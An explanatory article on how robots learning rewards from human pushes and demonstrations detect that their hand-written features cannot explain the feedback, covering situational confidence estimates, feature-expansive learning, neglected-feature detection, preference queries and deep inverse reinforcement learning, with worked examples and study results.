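# How a robot learns a new reward feature when human feedback does not fit the features it has

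## What is a reward feature, and what goes wrong when one is missing?

In reward learning, a robot infers from a person's behaviour how that person wants a task done. The robot scores possible ways of doing the task with a formula called a reward function, then plans the motion with the best score. Methods that have to learn quickly, from a single push or a few examples, usually build the score from a short list of features. A feature is a function that measures one aspect of a situation as a number, such as how high a cup is above the table or how far it tilts. Designers write the list in advance, and the robot learns only how much weight to give each feature.

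In the standard example of a missing feature, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee over a laptop, and a person nearby pushes the arm aside to prevent a spill. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) opens with this scene, and several other papers use it too. The robot can easily interpret the push if closeness to the laptop is one of its features, but otherwise it cannot represent the reason for the push. According to *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations* (2023), it then explains the push with the wrong feature, which hinders its learning. The same thing can happen when the robot has a laptop feature that does not work for the current arrangement of objects.

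### States, features and rewards

The state *s* of the robot and its surroundings consists of the positions of the arm's joints and of nearby objects at a given moment. Researchers call this unprocessed description the raw state. A trajectory τ is the sequence of states that the robot passes through in doing the task. A feature φ turns each state into a number. For example, the laptop feature in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) is zero whenever the arm is farther than a fixed radius from the laptop, and inside that radius it grows as the arm gets closer. A feature's total, Φ(τ), is the sum of its values along the trajectory.

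The reward is then a weighted sum of these totals. Signs are a nuisance here, because some papers treat features as things to maximise and others as costs to keep low, and *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* mixes the two conventions. In the formulas that follow, features count as costs:

R(τ) = −θ · Φ(τ) = −(θ₁Φ₁(τ) + θ₂Φ₂(τ) + …)

Each weight θᵢ sets how heavily the robot penalises feature *i*. The robot keeps the cup low when the weight on height is large and ignores height when the weight is zero.

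The robot has to learn the right weights from the person, who knows them at least implicitly. The person can convey them through a demonstration, which is a full example of the task, often given by guiding the robot's arm by hand. The person can also give a correction, which is a push or other intervention that changes what the robot is already doing. Inferring a reward function from either kind of behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

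Neither kind of input is clean. An arm with seven joints is awkward to steer, and people make mistakes. Researchers therefore usually assume that the person is "noisily rational", meaning that good trajectories are more likely than bad ones but nothing is certain. The usual formula comes from statistical physics, where it bears Boltzmann's name:

P(τ) ∝ exp(βR(τ))

Here P(τ) is the probability that the person chooses trajectory τ, and R(τ) is its reward. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the actual probabilities come from dividing by the sum (strictly, the integral) of the same expression over all the trajectories the person could have chosen. The number β, which is zero or more, sets how closely choices follow the reward. If the rewards of two trajectories differ by 1, the person is equally likely to pick either when β = 0. The better one is about 2.7 times as likely when β = 1, and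 about 148 times as likely when β = 5. Many methods fix β in advance, but a robot that estimates β can use the estimate to test its features.

### From a push to new weights

Robots that work near people most commonly handle being pushed with impedance control, in which the arm gives way like a spring and then returns to its planned path. This is safe, but the robot learns nothing, and a person who dislikes the path has to keep pushing until the task ends. In 2017, Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues proposed in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* that the robot should treat the push as evidence about the weights in its reward function. They argued that people usually intervene because the robot is doing something wrong, so its reward function must be wrong too.

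A push lasts only a moment, whereas the reward function scores whole trajectories. The method's first step is therefore to turn the push into a trajectory that the person might have preferred:

τ_H = τ + μA⁻¹U_H

In this formula, τ is the robot's planned trajectory and U_H records the force of the push, with zeros whenever nobody was pushing. The constant μ sets how far a given force bends the path. The matrix A determines the shape of the bend by linking each point on the path to its neighbours. Because of these links, a push at one point bends the path smoothly, like an elastic band held at both ends, instead of moving only that point.

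The robot now has two trajectories to compare, its own and the one that it attributes to the person. It looks for weights under which τ_H scores better than τ, but it also has a reason to stay close to its current weights, since one push is thin evidence. With β set to 1 and a standard approximation to the Boltzmann formula, the new weights θ' are those that maximise

−θ' · (Φ(τ_H) − Φ(τ)) − ‖θ' − θ‖² / 2α

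The first term rewards weights that favour the person's trajectory, and the second penalises large changes. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update rule:

θ' = θ − α(Φ(τ_H) − Φ(τ))

A feature's penalty goes up if the push lowers that feature's total, and down if the push raises it. The constant α sets how far the weights move for a given change in the total. The robot then plans a new trajectory with the new weights and continues the task.

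As an invented example, suppose that the robot has features for height, tilt and closeness to the laptop, with weights of 1.0, 1.0 and 0, and that α is 0.5. The person pushes the arm away from the laptop, which lowers the summed closeness from 1.5 to 0.3. The rule then raises the laptop weight by 0.5 × 1.2, to 0.6, and the robot plans its next path around the laptop.

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people and a seven-joint arm that carried a cup. In three separate tasks, the robot had to learn to keep the cup upright, keep it near the table, and keep it away from a laptop. Compared with impedance control, learning from pushes significantly reduced the force that people applied and the time they spent pushing, and it brought the robot closer to the intended behaviour. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the learning robot's understanding of their wishes at 5.1, compared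 with 1.7 for the impedance-controlled robot, but they did not find it any more predictable. The robot was not missing a feature it needed in any of these tasks, because it had one for its speed and one for whatever the person was about to correct. In the laptop task, for example, it already had a laptop feature, and only the weight was wrong.

Even with a complete list, a push can teach too much. Someone who moves the arm aside will often lift it a little as well. Suppose that in the example above summed height goes from 2.0 to 2.6. The rule then also lowers the height penalty, by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, although the person had no quarrel with the height. In 2018 the researchers behind the 2017 method published a remedy: assume that each correction concerns one feature, and update only the weight of the feature whose total changed most. Closeness changed by 1.2 and height by 0.6, so the robot would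 adjust the laptop weight and leave height alone. (The comparison makes sense only if the features are on similar scales, which the method requires.)

Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) give the fullest account of this rule and its results in *Physical Interaction as Communication*. In a simulation where a person kept accidentally pulling the cup towards their body, the robot needed correcting at an average of 5.2 moments when it updated every weight and 3.6 when it updated only one. A study with twelve people gave more mixed results. When the weights on cup tilt and table distance both started out wrong, updating one at a time gave better final weights. When only the table weight was wrong, the rule protected the tilt weight but learned the table weight less accurately. Participants felt they had less to undo when the robot updated one weight at a time, but the time and force they spent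 pushing did not differ significantly.

### The same push without the laptop feature

Without closeness to the laptop on its list, the robot knows only height and cup tilt. The same push raises summed height from 2.0 to 2.6 and leaves tilt unchanged. With α = 0.5, the height penalty falls by 0.3, from 1.0 to 0.7, and no other weight changes, so the robot wrongly learns that height matters less.

The robot's next plan may well cross the laptop again, because the reward function gives the same score to a path over the laptop and a path beside it at the same height and tilt. The robot is also more likely than before to raise the cup when that helps keep it level, though the person would not want a spill from higher up. If the person pushes three more times in the same way, the height weight drops to −0.2, and the robot starts to prefer carrying the cup high. Updating one feature at a time does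 not help, because height is the feature that changed most. If the person had pushed exactly sideways, with no change in height, the weights would have stayed the same and the robot would have gone back to its old path.

A mistaken weight on height can also affect the robot's behaviour in other situations, because a learned reward function generalises. Losey and colleagues present this as an advantage, since a person who corrects the robot's distance from one table also teaches it how to behave at a second table.

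The 2020 paper by Bobu and colleagues gives an example of this failure. The robot's only task feature was distance from the table, and a person pushed the arm to keep a mug upright. A robot that trusted every correction changed the weight it gave to distance from the table, although the person had given it no reason to, and its path began to oscillate. When the person pushed the arm down towards the table, the same method learned the right weight, because the robot now had a feature for what the person cared about.

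Bobu and colleagues call the general problem objective space misspecification. It occurs when the person's true preference lies far from every reward function the robot can express. A wrong weight is a milder fault, because enough corrections should lead the robot to the right weights. Under misspecification no weights are right, so further corrections only replace one wrong reward function with another.

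### Why uncertainty about the weights does not help

To make the robot less sure of itself, we can have it keep a probability for every candidate set of weights, instead of one best guess, and update them all by Bayes' rule. Several methods do this, and it is useful when the right candidate is in the set. But Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with one another. Suppose there are three, equally plausible at the start, and the push over the laptop has a probability of 0.001 under the first, 0.002 under the second and 0.007 under the third. The push is very unlikely under all three. Bayes' rule divides each number by their sum, 0.010, which gives the robot beliefs of 10%, 20% and 70%. It now looks fairly confident in the third candidate, and its beliefs no longer show that every candidate explained the push badly.

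Cautious planning does not solve the problem either. The robot could choose a trajectory that does well on average across all the candidates, or one that avoids the worst case. But if every candidate lacks a laptop feature, each gives equal scores to two paths that differ only in whether they cross the laptop, so the paths' average and worst-case scores are equal too. The robot is uncertain only about how much height and tilt matter, but the person was concerned about the laptop.

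### Why designers cannot list every feature beforehand

A designer who has heard of the laptop problem can add a laptop feature to the robot's list, but the designer of a household robot does not know what a given family owns or how they want it handled. Some people will want the robot to treat fragile objects gently, which requires a feature for fragility. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* also gives examples from outside the home. A factory worker may care about the rotation of a part that the robot hands over when its programmers considered only position, and a passenger in a self-driving car may care about its speed through curves.

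*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) points out that the space of possible reward functions is infinite-dimensional, and that any finite list of features restricts the robot to a small part of it. This holds however the robot combines the features, so replacing the weighted sum with a neural network over the same list does not recover what the list left out. Even when the designer has thought of a feature, writing it down can take a lot of trial and error.

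A very long feature list makes it harder for a robot to learn from little feedback. A short list lets it learn from one push because there are few possible explanations for the push. With a longer list, a robot that sees a single demonstration avoiding a laptop might equally conclude that the person likes to keep cups upright or prefers curved paths. Deep IRL, which uses a neural network to learn the reward from the raw state, needs no feature list, but it needs far more data, and more varied data, to rule out wrong explanations.

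In *QuickLAP* (2026), Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues still make the same trade-off. They combine physical corrections with spoken comments, building on the 2017 update and a linear reward. Their driving simulator used up to six features: distance to cones, puddles and other cars, position in the lane, risk of leaving the road, and speed. They list the reliance on pre-defined features as a limitation. If a passenger steered that car away from a cyclist, the car could attribute the correction only to some combination of those six features.

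## How can a robot tell that its features do not explain the feedback?

Ranking candidate reward functions does not tell a robot whether even the best one explains a person's push well. In their 2020 paper, Bobu and colleagues have the robot use the person's input to estimate β in the Boltzmann formula, and they call this estimate situational confidence. It is high when some set of weights makes the person's behaviour look sensible, and low when the behaviour looks almost random under every set of weights. A likely reason for a low estimate is that the person cares about something for which the robot has no feature. The idea comes from research on predicting where pedestrians will walk, in which a robot becomes less confident in its predictions when people move unexpectedly.

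### Estimating β from a demonstration

The robot starts with a joint belief b(θ, β), which gives a probability to every combination of weights and confidence. When the person demonstrates a trajectory τ, the robot updates this belief with Bayes' rule:

b'(θ, β) ∝ P(τ | θ, β) · b(θ, β)

Here P(τ | θ, β) is the Boltzmann probability of the demonstration τ given weights θ and a value of β. Because this robot estimates β instead of keeping it fixed, it can infer that β is close to zero, where all trajectories are about equally likely whatever the weights.

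The same rule works for any kind of input. Suppose again that a push has a probability of 0.001, 0.002 or 0.007 under three candidate sets of weights. With β fixed, Bayes' rule turned these into beliefs of 10%, 20% and 70%. Now let the robot also consider β = 0, which it considers equally likely beforehand. If the person could have pushed in 100 different ways, each push has a probability of 0.01 at β = 0 under all three candidates, higher than any of the original figures. After the push, the robot puts 75% of its belief on β = 0, and its beliefs in the three candidates move back towards equality, to 27.5%, 30% and 42.5%. It has learned little about the weights, but the high probability of β = 0 is a sign that its features may be inadequate.

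Doubling every weight and halving β gives the same probabilities, so β is meaningful only if the overall size of the weights is fixed. Bobu and colleagues therefore require the squares of the weights to sum to 1. To keep the calculation manageable, they use 19 sets of weights, nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and 1,500 sample trajectories instead of every trajectory the person could have chosen.

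In a test of the method, twelve people guided a seven-joint arm by hand as it carried a coffee cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and closeness to the laptop. When the task was to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right weights. The other two came too close to the laptop. With all 12 combined, the robot still found the right weights, but the most probable β was about 1, compared with 100 for a single good demonstration. When the task was to keep the cup away from the person's own body, for which the robot had no feature, its belief spread evenly over all the weights at low values of β, whether it used single demonstrations or all 12 together.

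### Estimating β from a push

The joint update is too slow for a robot that has to respond while someone is pushing it. For corrections, Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut based on effort. They assume that the person first decides what feature values the path should have, then chooses a push that produces them. Pushes that produce the same feature values earn the same reward, so they differ only in effort. Someone who was trying to change the known features should have wasted little effort.

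Let a_H be the person's push and ‖a_H‖² its squared effort. Let a_H* be the push that would have produced the same known feature values with the least effort. After an approximation, the probability of the actual push depends on β as follows:

P(a_H | β) ∝ β^(k/2) · exp(−βλ(‖a_H‖² − ‖a_H*‖²))

The constant k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ sets how much the person is assumed to mind effort. Wasted effort makes a high β improbable through the exponential, while the factor in front favours a high β. The two balance at the most likely value, which the robot takes as its estimate β̂:

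β̂ = k / (2λ(‖a_H‖² − ‖a_H*‖²))

Since k and λ do not change from push to push, β̂ ∝ 1/(‖a_H‖² − ‖a_H*‖²).

Suppose a person pushes the cup down towards the table with a squared effort of 4.0, and the smallest push with the same effect on height and tilt would have needed 3.8. The difference is 0.2. Now suppose the person pushes the arm sideways, away from a laptop, again with a squared effort of 4.0, and lifts it a little in the process. A robot without a laptop feature registers only the lift, which an upward push with a squared effort of 1.0 would have achieved, so the difference is 3.0. The robot's confidence is inversely proportional to this difference, so it is 15 times lower for the sideways push than for the downward one.

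The formula depends on the difference between the efforts, not their ratio, so a very light push gets a high estimate whatever its direction. If someone nudges the arm sideways with a squared effort of 0.2 and changes neither height nor tilt, the lowest-effort equivalent is no push at all. The difference is again 0.2, so the nudge gets an estimate of 5, the same as the efficient push towards the table.

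### Learning less from unexplained pushes

To find out what values of β̂ to expect, Bobu and colleagues asked another twelve people to correct the arm's distance from the table, its distance from the person, or the angle of the cup. The robot did not learn during these trials. The researchers then calculated what β̂ would have been if the robot had known various subsets of the features, so the same push could count as explained in one calculation and unexplained in another. The estimates for unexplained pushes were close to zero. Those for explained pushes were significantly higher (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017), but they varied widely because some people pushed more accurately than others. The unexplained pushes still changed the known features by a noticeable amount, so a robot that trusts every push learns the wrong thing from them.

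These recordings also provide the calibration for a more cautious learning rule. Let E = 1 if the known features explain a push and E = 0 if they do not. Because the researchers had told people what to correct, they knew E for every recorded push and could fit one curve to the estimates for E = 1 and another to those for E = 0. (They did this separately for each feature, because people often change several by accident.) A robot can then use the curves to turn a new β̂ into a probability that E = 1. The update becomes

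θ' = θ − α · w · (Φ(τ_H) − Φ(τ))

The new factor w, which lies between 0 and 1, is the share of the evidence in favour of E = 1. It depends on both β̂ and the size of the change in the features. With w = 1 the update is the same as the 2017 rule, and with w = 0 the push changes nothing. In the laptop example, the 2017 rule lowered the height penalty by 0.3, but with w = 0.1 the penalty falls by only 0.03.

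Twelve participants, ten of them with a technical background, then corrected a robot on four tasks. Each participant did every task with both the 2017 rule and the new one. In two tasks the robot carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. The main measure was regret, defined here as the gap in feature values between the robot's path and the path participants had to teach.

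When the feature was missing, the new rule led to significantly lower regret (p = 0.001), and the weights changed less (p = 0.0025). When the robot had the feature, neither measure differed significantly between the rules, though a study of twelve people could easily miss a modest disadvantage of the new rule. Participants reported less unintended learning with the new rule (p = 0.0046), but they did not feel that the robot understood or completed the task better. This makes sense because the new rule protects weights that were already right but does not teach the robot what the person wanted.

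### Other reasons for a low estimate

A low β̂ means that a push was an inefficient way to change the known features. A missing feature would explain this, but so would a clumsy push, since someone who wants the cup lower may shove the arm at an awkward angle. The Boltzmann formula may also be a poor model of how people choose, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish this from a missing feature. A known feature can also stop working because an object has moved.

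The robot's confidence can also be low when no feature is missing, as it was for the twelve people who gave demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup close to the table, the robot had a feature for that, defined as the sum of the cup's distances from the table at every point on the path. The best path by this definition drops to the table at once and stays there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which is smoother and more natural. Their demonstrations looked noisy to the robot, and a single one did not clearly identify the right weights.

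Calibration solves part of the problem because the curve for explained pushes is based on recordings of real people, so it already allows for ordinary clumsiness. The curve will fit less well for someone whose pushes are much less steady than those in the recordings, and the robot may then attribute that person's unsteadiness to an unknown preference.

More input also helps, because random errors tend to cancel out while the mismatch caused by a missing feature persists. With all 12 demonstrations of the table task, the robot did find the right weights, with reasonably high confidence. But in the method for corrections, the robot judges each push separately. The same is true of Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), the 2021 method in which the robot pauses the task and asks the person to teach it a new feature if β̂ is too low. According to the fuller account Bobu and colleagues published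 in 2022, the robot bases β̂ on only the first recorded movement of a push.

FERL does not let the person tell the robot that a push was just badly aimed. Bobu and colleagues reasonably assume that people who correct a robot know what they were trying to correct. This matters for teaching, but the robot does not use that knowledge to check its diagnosis. In the 2022 paper, they suggest that future work could have the robot estimate its confidence again after learning a feature, to check whether the enlarged set explains what the person did. If the estimate stayed low, the robot would have reason to doubt the new feature.

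A robot can also make the opposite error, when a known feature happens to fit behaviour that had another purpose. In one version of the demonstration experiment, people again kept the cup away from their bodies, but from a different starting position. Some of their paths also stayed well clear of the laptop, and from these the robot concluded with high confidence that people were avoiding the laptop. Other paths were the shortest that avoided the body, and these left the robot with low confidence. When the robot combined all 12 paths, its confidence stayed low, but avoiding the laptop still looked slightly more plausible than the alternatives. To detect the missing feature, the robot needed examples in which avoiding the body and avoiding the laptop required different paths.

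A richer set of features makes this error more likely, since some combination of them may fit almost any single input. The same is true of the effort formula, because each added feature is another value that a_H* has to match, so the least possible effort and β̂ can only stay the same or rise. Calculating a separate β̂ for each feature avoids this, but then a longer list gives a push more chances to look efficient for one of them. Bobu and colleagues consider the difficulty fundamental and see more varied input as the only remedy.

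### Where to set the threshold

A robot can partly discount a push, but it needs a threshold, ε, to decide whether to ask for a new feature. In FERL, the robot updates its weights as usual if β̂ is above ε and asks for a feature if β̂ is below it. For demonstrations, the 2020 paper proposes that the robot flag a problem with its features if the most probable β is below ε for every set of weights.

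The two pushes from before scored 5 and 0.33. A clumsy push towards the table, with a squared effort of 4.0 where 3.0 would have been enough, scores 1. A threshold of 0.5 sorts all three correctly, because only the push away from the laptop falls below it. With a threshold of 2, the robot also queries the clumsy push, and the person has to stop and give a series of guided movements to teach it about height, for which it already has a feature. With a threshold of 0.2, the robot accepts the push away from the laptop and lowers its height penalty. The person will probably have to push the robot away from the laptop again, and may later have to correct the height as well.

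A false alarm wastes time, but the person knows it has happened. A missed feature can be harder to notice, because the mistaken weight may only cause trouble in a later task. This favors setting the threshold fairly high when teaching a feature is quick, and lower when it takes a lot of work.

Researchers have set the threshold ε by hand. Bobu and colleagues used ε = 0.1 for FERL without much tuning, and in 2020 they suggested calibrating it on a few simulated demonstrations. A value that suits one system may not suit another, because β̂ for corrections also depends on the chosen λ. The FERL experiments measured how well people could teach a feature that the researchers had removed, so they do not show how often the robot would ask for a feature it did not need or fail to ask for one it needed.

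Discounting by degrees avoids a sharp cut-off, but it also needs calibration. One setting controls how much the known features are expected to vary when a push is unrelated to them. If this setting is far too high or far too low, w approaches 1 and the robot again treats every push as reliable. Bobu and colleagues had no automatic way to choose the setting.

### When the robot has the feature but the person neglects it

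A robot can have every feature it needs and still learn the wrong weights when the person's teaching leaves a feature underspecified, meaning it does not show how much that feature matters. Someone who demonstrates how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass the laptop at a different distance each time. The robot has a laptop feature, but it cannot tell whether the person does not care about the laptop or was too busy to think about it.

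Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe a way to detect this. They give each feature its own β, which measures how carefully the person attended to it:

P(τ) ∝ exp(−(β₁θ₁Φ₁(τ) + β₂θ₂Φ₂(τ) + …))

The robot cannot tell from demonstrations alone whether the person does not care about feature 1 or cares but was not attending to it. In the formula, θ₁ = 0 in the first case and β₁ = 0 in the second. The product is zero in both cases, so the demonstrations look the same.

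The robot can at least work out which features to ask about, because people tend to keep a feature steady when they attend to it. Suppose that total cup tilt is 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in three demonstrations, while total closeness to the laptop is 0.1, 1.5 and 2.9. The variances are 0.01 and 1.96, so the person probably controlled the tilt and neglected the laptop.

Some features naturally vary more than others, so the robot needs to know what counts as a large variance for each one. Merker and colleagues simulate demonstrators for every possible combination of features a person might attend to. For each feature, they fit one curve to the variances from demonstrators who attended to it and another to the variances from those who did not. The robot then considers every set of features that the person might have neglected, calculates how well each set accounts for the variances it observed, and picks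 the most probable. There are 16 such sets for four features and 256 for eight.

This would also pick out features that have nothing to do with the task. For example, the distance from a coffee cup to a fork varies a lot because nobody controls it, but asking about it would waste the person's time. Merker and colleagues therefore have a language model, GPT-5.2, filter the list first. For each feature, they prompt it to say whether a typical person would consider the feature necessary for the task, and to answer no in unclear cases. The model does not check whether the list is complete. Because the prompt refers to a typical person, the filter may also remove a feature that matters to a particular household with unusual preferences.

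After choosing the features, the robot names them and asks for more demonstrations that focus on them. When it learns from the new demonstrations, it assigns a high β to the named features and a low β to the rest. It does the reverse for the original demonstrations.

In simulation, a robot arm carried a cup past a laptop and a person, with 10 initial demonstrations and up to five more on request. When the initial demonstrations neglected one of four features, the method recovered the intended reward better than asking about features at random. It also did better when they neglected two features, though how much better depended on which two. When the researchers added distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker as distracting features, the method with its filter still did at least as well as random questions.

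A study with twelve people and a real robot arm tested whether naming the feature helps. Before each set of new demonstrations, the robot gave no guidance, showed the path it would currently take, or named the feature it was uncertain about. On a scale where 1 is the full range of rewards among the test trajectories, the score rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, and fell by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 when it showed its path. The differences were significant, but the improvement was small, at about 2% of the range.

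The improvement also depended on the separate β values. When the robot treated all demonstrations alike, naming the feature led to a fall of 0.017, similar to the results in the other conditions. When it used the separate values in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. Merker and colleagues argue that the separate values are justified only when the robot has told the person what to attend to, because otherwise it cannot determine what they were attending to. On that view, naming a feature helps mainly by guiding how the robot interprets the demonstrations that follow.

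People also understood the request in different ways. When told that the robot was uncertain about its distance from the laptop, some showed it a safe working distance and others moved the arm as far away as they could. Naming the feature did not significantly reduce their workload. Only five of the twelve people preferred it, and five preferred to see the robot's path.

The study did not test the detector, because the robot always named the right feature. It also did not test whether a question can distinguish someone who neglects a feature from someone who doesn't care about it, since the researchers had told everyone beforehand that all four features mattered. For real use, Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot first ask whether a feature matters, and only then request demonstrations.

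### Asking which of two paths is better

Asking for more demonstrations puts the work back on someone who has already struggled to convey the feature. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) proposes that the robot instead show the person two paths and ask which is better. The method starts from the detector's results.

The robot sorts its features into those the person taught well, those the person neglected and those that are irrelevant. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught features. For the neglected ones, it discards its estimates and treats all weights as equally plausible, and for the irrelevant ones, it assumes weights near zero. It then asks the person about the pair of paths from which it expects to learn the most about the weights. Since nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, the two paths tend to differ in those. The robot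 can also name the neglected features and ask the person to focus on them.

Merker and colleagues compared this with the standard method, which starts from whatever the demonstrations seemed to show, including any mistakes about neglected features. They simulated two scenes, a cup near a laptop and a utensil near a stove, with one or two neglected features. On average, the new starting point gave 13.0% higher reward after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions, when the neglected features were the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at that person.

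If the detector wrongly lists a well-taught feature as neglected, the robot discards a good estimate and performs worse until the answers make up for the loss. When only one feature was neglected, asking the simulated person to focus on it helped at first, but the reward later declined. From the answers, the robot learned that the feature mattered, but not how much it mattered compared with the others.

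Twelve people then watched simulated paths on a screen and answered ten questions in each of two tasks, under four conditions. The conditions combined the standard or the new starting point with naming or not naming the feature. The new starting point improved the learned reward (F(1,11) = 126.68, p < 0.001), and so did naming the feature (F(1,11) = 71.92, p < 0.001). Each also increased the benefit of the other. Naming the feature made the questions easier to answer and reduced the workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale, but participants did not significantly prefer it. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the rest.

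These effects are much clearer than those in the earlier study with demonstrations, but the conditions were favourable. The initial demonstrations came from a simulated person, and the robot always knew which features that person had neglected. The results show how useful a correct diagnosis can be, but not how often the detector would be correct with real demonstrations.

Answering the questions was also less physically demanding than giving demonstrations. Participants rated the physical demand at 3.8 out of 100, compared with 31.7 among those who guided the arm by hand in the earlier study. Overall workload was 17.4, compared with 24.2, but that difference was not significant. The two groups were also different people.

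Merker and colleagues also ran the learned behaviour on a real arm that carried a knife through a kitchen, past a stove and a cat. When the initial demonstrations had neglected the cat, the standard method still moved the knife much closer to it after ten questions. With the new starting point, the arm kept clear of the cat and the stove and pointed the blade away from the cat.

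## What can the robot do besides discarding unexplained feedback?

A robot that discounts an unexplained push avoids learning something false, but its next path crosses the laptop again. Stopping would be safer, but the robot would not deliver the coffee. To do what the person wants, the robot needs more information from them, and methods differ in what the person has to provide.

### Handing back control

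The robot can let the person do the task. This suits shared autonomy, in which a person steers an arm with a joystick or keyboard while the robot guesses the person's goal and helps to reach it. If the robot does not know the goal, it steers towards a different one and the person has to steer against it. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) uses an estimate of β to prevent this.

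Their robot has a list of intents, meaning tasks the person might be trying to do, and each intent is a complete cost function C. For reaching a goal, the cost can be the summed distance to it. For pouring, it can be a neural network. While the person steers, the robot calculates for each intent how much cost the person's movements have wasted so far:

D = C(path so far) + C(best way to finish from here) − C(best path from the start)

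Its confidence in that intent is

β̂ = tk / 2D

where t is the number of time steps so far and k is the number of dimensions of the robot's action. People have more chances to make mistakes as time passes, and the t corrects for this. (Zurek and colleagues also add a constant to D, so that perfect steering does not make β̂ infinite.)

The robot then picks the most probable intent, works out the best next action for it, u*, and blends this with the person's own action, u_H:

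u = h · u_H + (1 − h) · u*, with h = min(1, 1/β̂)

Suppose tk is 60. If the person has wasted 7.5 units of cost, β̂ is 4 and the person's share of control, h, is 25%. If they have wasted 60 units, β̂ is 0.5 and they have full control. When β̂ is below a threshold for every intent on the list, the robot concludes that the person's intent is missing. It asks for demonstrations, learns a new cost function from them and adds it to the list.

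In a case study, Zurek and colleagues had the arm follow an ideal path to a goal the robot did not know. Because Bayes' rule only compares the known goals with each other, the robot's belief in one of them quickly rose to 1. If the robot had shared control according to this belief, it would have taken all control from the person. But β̂ stayed low for every known goal, so using β̂ instead would have left the person in full control.

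Eleven people, most with a technical background, then used a keyboard to steer a simulated seven-joint arm. They tried the new method, no assistance, and an older method that gives the robot more control as the arm approaches the goal the robot has predicted. When the robot knew the goal, the new method reduced key presses and error compared with no assistance, and it did about as well as the older method. When the person wanted to reach a goal the robot did not know or pour from a cup, the new method required less effort than the older one (p = 0.0005) and led to smaller errors (p = 0.005). The older method kept pulling the arm to a known goal near the person's route. In the pouring task, the older method produced the most efficient movements of the three conditions, apparently because it forced people to the wrong place and they never poured.

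Before it learned the new intents, the robot performed much like one that gave no assistance. Participants rated it and the other two methods poorly for understanding, ease and usefulness on the unfamiliar tasks. The robot's ratings improved only after it learned from five demonstrations that participants gave of each task. It then significantly reduced participants' effort compared with no assistance (p < 0.0001), although it did not reduce error or improve efficiency in the simple reaching task.

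The robot learns a whole intent this way rather than a separate feature. Someone who demonstrates how to carry coffee around a laptop teaches it one cost function for that task. If they later want it to carry a knife around the laptop, they have to demonstrate again, because the robot has no separate measure of closeness to the laptop to reuse. Unsteady demonstrations, like unsteady pushes, can also lead the robot to treat a familiar task as a new one.

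### Learning a reward from the raw state

Zurek and colleagues learned the new cost functions with deep IRL. A robot that lacks a feature could do the same by asking for demonstrations and learning from the raw state, so nobody would have to name the missing feature. The usual method is maximum entropy IRL (ME-IRL). Infinitely many reward functions could explain an expert's behaviour (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026), so ME-IRL finds the probability distribution over trajectories that matches the expert's average feature totals and is otherwise as spread out as possible. This gives the Boltzmann formula with β fixed at 1.

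Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network. Let R_ω(τ) be the reward that a network with parameters ω gives to trajectory τ. Training adjusts ω to make the demonstrations as probable as possible, which means moving it repeatedly in this direction:

∇L ≈ [average of ∇R_ω(τ) over the demonstrations] − [average of ∇R_ω(τ) over the robot's own trajectories]

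Changing the parameters in the direction of the gradient ∇R_ω(τ) raises the reward of τ fastest. The first term therefore raises the reward of what the person did, and the second lowers the reward of what the robot would do under its current reward function. The robot then generates new trajectories and repeats the comparison until the two averages agree. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the update compares feature totals. The 2017 rule for pushes makes the same comparison, but uses a single path bent by the push instead of demonstrations.

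On a grid, the calculation counts visits to each cell. If the demonstrators enter a cell twice on average and the current reward function would lead the robot to enter it five times, training lowers that cell's reward. The network also lowers the reward of similar-looking cells.

Wulfmeier and colleagues count the robot's expected visits by solving the whole planning problem after every change to the network. This is practical on a small grid, but not for an arm handling objects whose physical properties nobody has modelled. In *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016), the robot practises instead. It tries the task, uses the resulting trajectories to update the cost function, improves its controller with the new cost, and tries again. Each trajectory gets a weight that corrects for how likely the controller was to produce it. A real robot used this method to learn from human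 demonstrations how to place a dish gently in a rack, without hand-written cost features.

The robot can keep the features it already has and add to them what it learns from demonstrations. In the version of ME-IRL that Bobu and colleagues used as a baseline for FERL, a network reduces the 27 numbers that describe the raw state (the positions of joints and objects and the orientation of the robot's hand) to a single number. A last layer combines that number with the known features. The number could come to measure closeness to the laptop, but the training only requires the total reward to explain the demonstrations.

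### Why many rewards fit the same demonstrations

Suppose the laptop is on the left of the table in every demonstration, and the person carries the cup around the right side. A reward function that penalises closeness to the laptop would produce these paths, but so might one that favours the right half of the table. If both make the robot's trajectories match the demonstrations, the gradient is zero for both, so training does not favour either. The robot's behaviour under the two functions differs only when someone moves the laptop to the right. A few demonstrations with the laptop elsewhere would rule out this mistake, but a raw state of 27 numbers allows many other coincidences, and a larger state allows more.

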